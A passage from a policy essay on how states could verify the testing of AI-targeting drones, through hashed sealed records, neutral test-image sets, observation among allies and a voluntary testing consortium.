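Sealed records could make this harder. Before a test, the state would record its plan, the model version and the pass mark in a file. It would then run the file through a cryptographic hash function, which converts any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the fingerprint or create a second file that matches it. The state would deposit the fingerprint with the consortium and keep the file secret, then do the same with the results.

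If the weapon later hit a school, the state could show the files to an agreed investigator, who would recompute the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had altered the records since the deposit. A numbered series of deposits would also reveal 13 earlier plans for the same weapon. The state needs to add a long random string to each file before hashing it. Without the string, a rival who guessed that a file contained only a score between 0 and 100 could compute all 101 fingerprints and see which one matched.

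The method can show that a record is unchanged, but not that it was true when it was written. A state could leave a failed test out of the series, or refuse to open the files after an accident, although refusing would look bad. Investigators also can't be sure that the drone in the field carried the model that passed, because a technician can replace a drone's software in minutes. Someone who captured the drone could compare its model's fingerprint with a deposited one, if the state had sealed the model separately without a secret string and hadn't encrypted the drone's memory.

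Another remedy is for a neutral body to supply test images that no developer has seen. A state could run the test in its own laboratory and report only whether the weapon passed. But the laboratory would then have the images and could train on them, so each test would need new ones. If 20 states each tested two weapons a year with 7,500 non-targets per test, the body would have to find and label 300,000 non-targets every year. The images would also have to match each weapon's camera and usual operating height, since a change in either can sharply reduce a detector's score. A state may not want to disclose those details.

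Allies can do better because they already share secrets. A Dutch team could watch British trials, choose some of the conditions on the day and see every failure. NATO's test centres might be a natural place for this. Such observation would stop a member's procurement officials from being the only judges of their own weapon, though it would not reassure Russia or China. Rivals could more realistically begin as the CNAS practices suggest, by publishing parts of their testing process, exchanging lessons and considering common standards for investigating serious incidents.

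### If the major powers stay out

Unlike a binding treaty, a voluntary consortium might be tolerable to the states that opposed binding rules in November. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control, and a consortium in which each state tests its own weapons comes close to that. But self-testing also makes the certificates weak, and adding inspections to strengthen them would probably drive away the members whose weapons matter most.

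States could start a testing consortium without the United States, Russia and China. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines negotiated their treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1997, and those three countries never joined. A consortium without them would leave many of the most advanced AI weapons unexamined, but it might still influence countries that sell weapons. If 40 governments agreed to buy only drones with a test report in the common format, a manufacturer in a non-member country would have a commercial reason to produce the report, just as carmakers meet the safety rules of the countries they export to.

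This leverage is weakest when buyers are desperate. A country under attack will take whatever drones it can get, tested or not, and use them in the conditions where an untested model is most likely to fail. The consortium could prepare by agreeing in peacetime on a short emergency test, perhaps using 59 targets and a few hundred civilian vehicles filmed near the front. The test would support only modest claims about the weapon, but a brigade could complete it in days.
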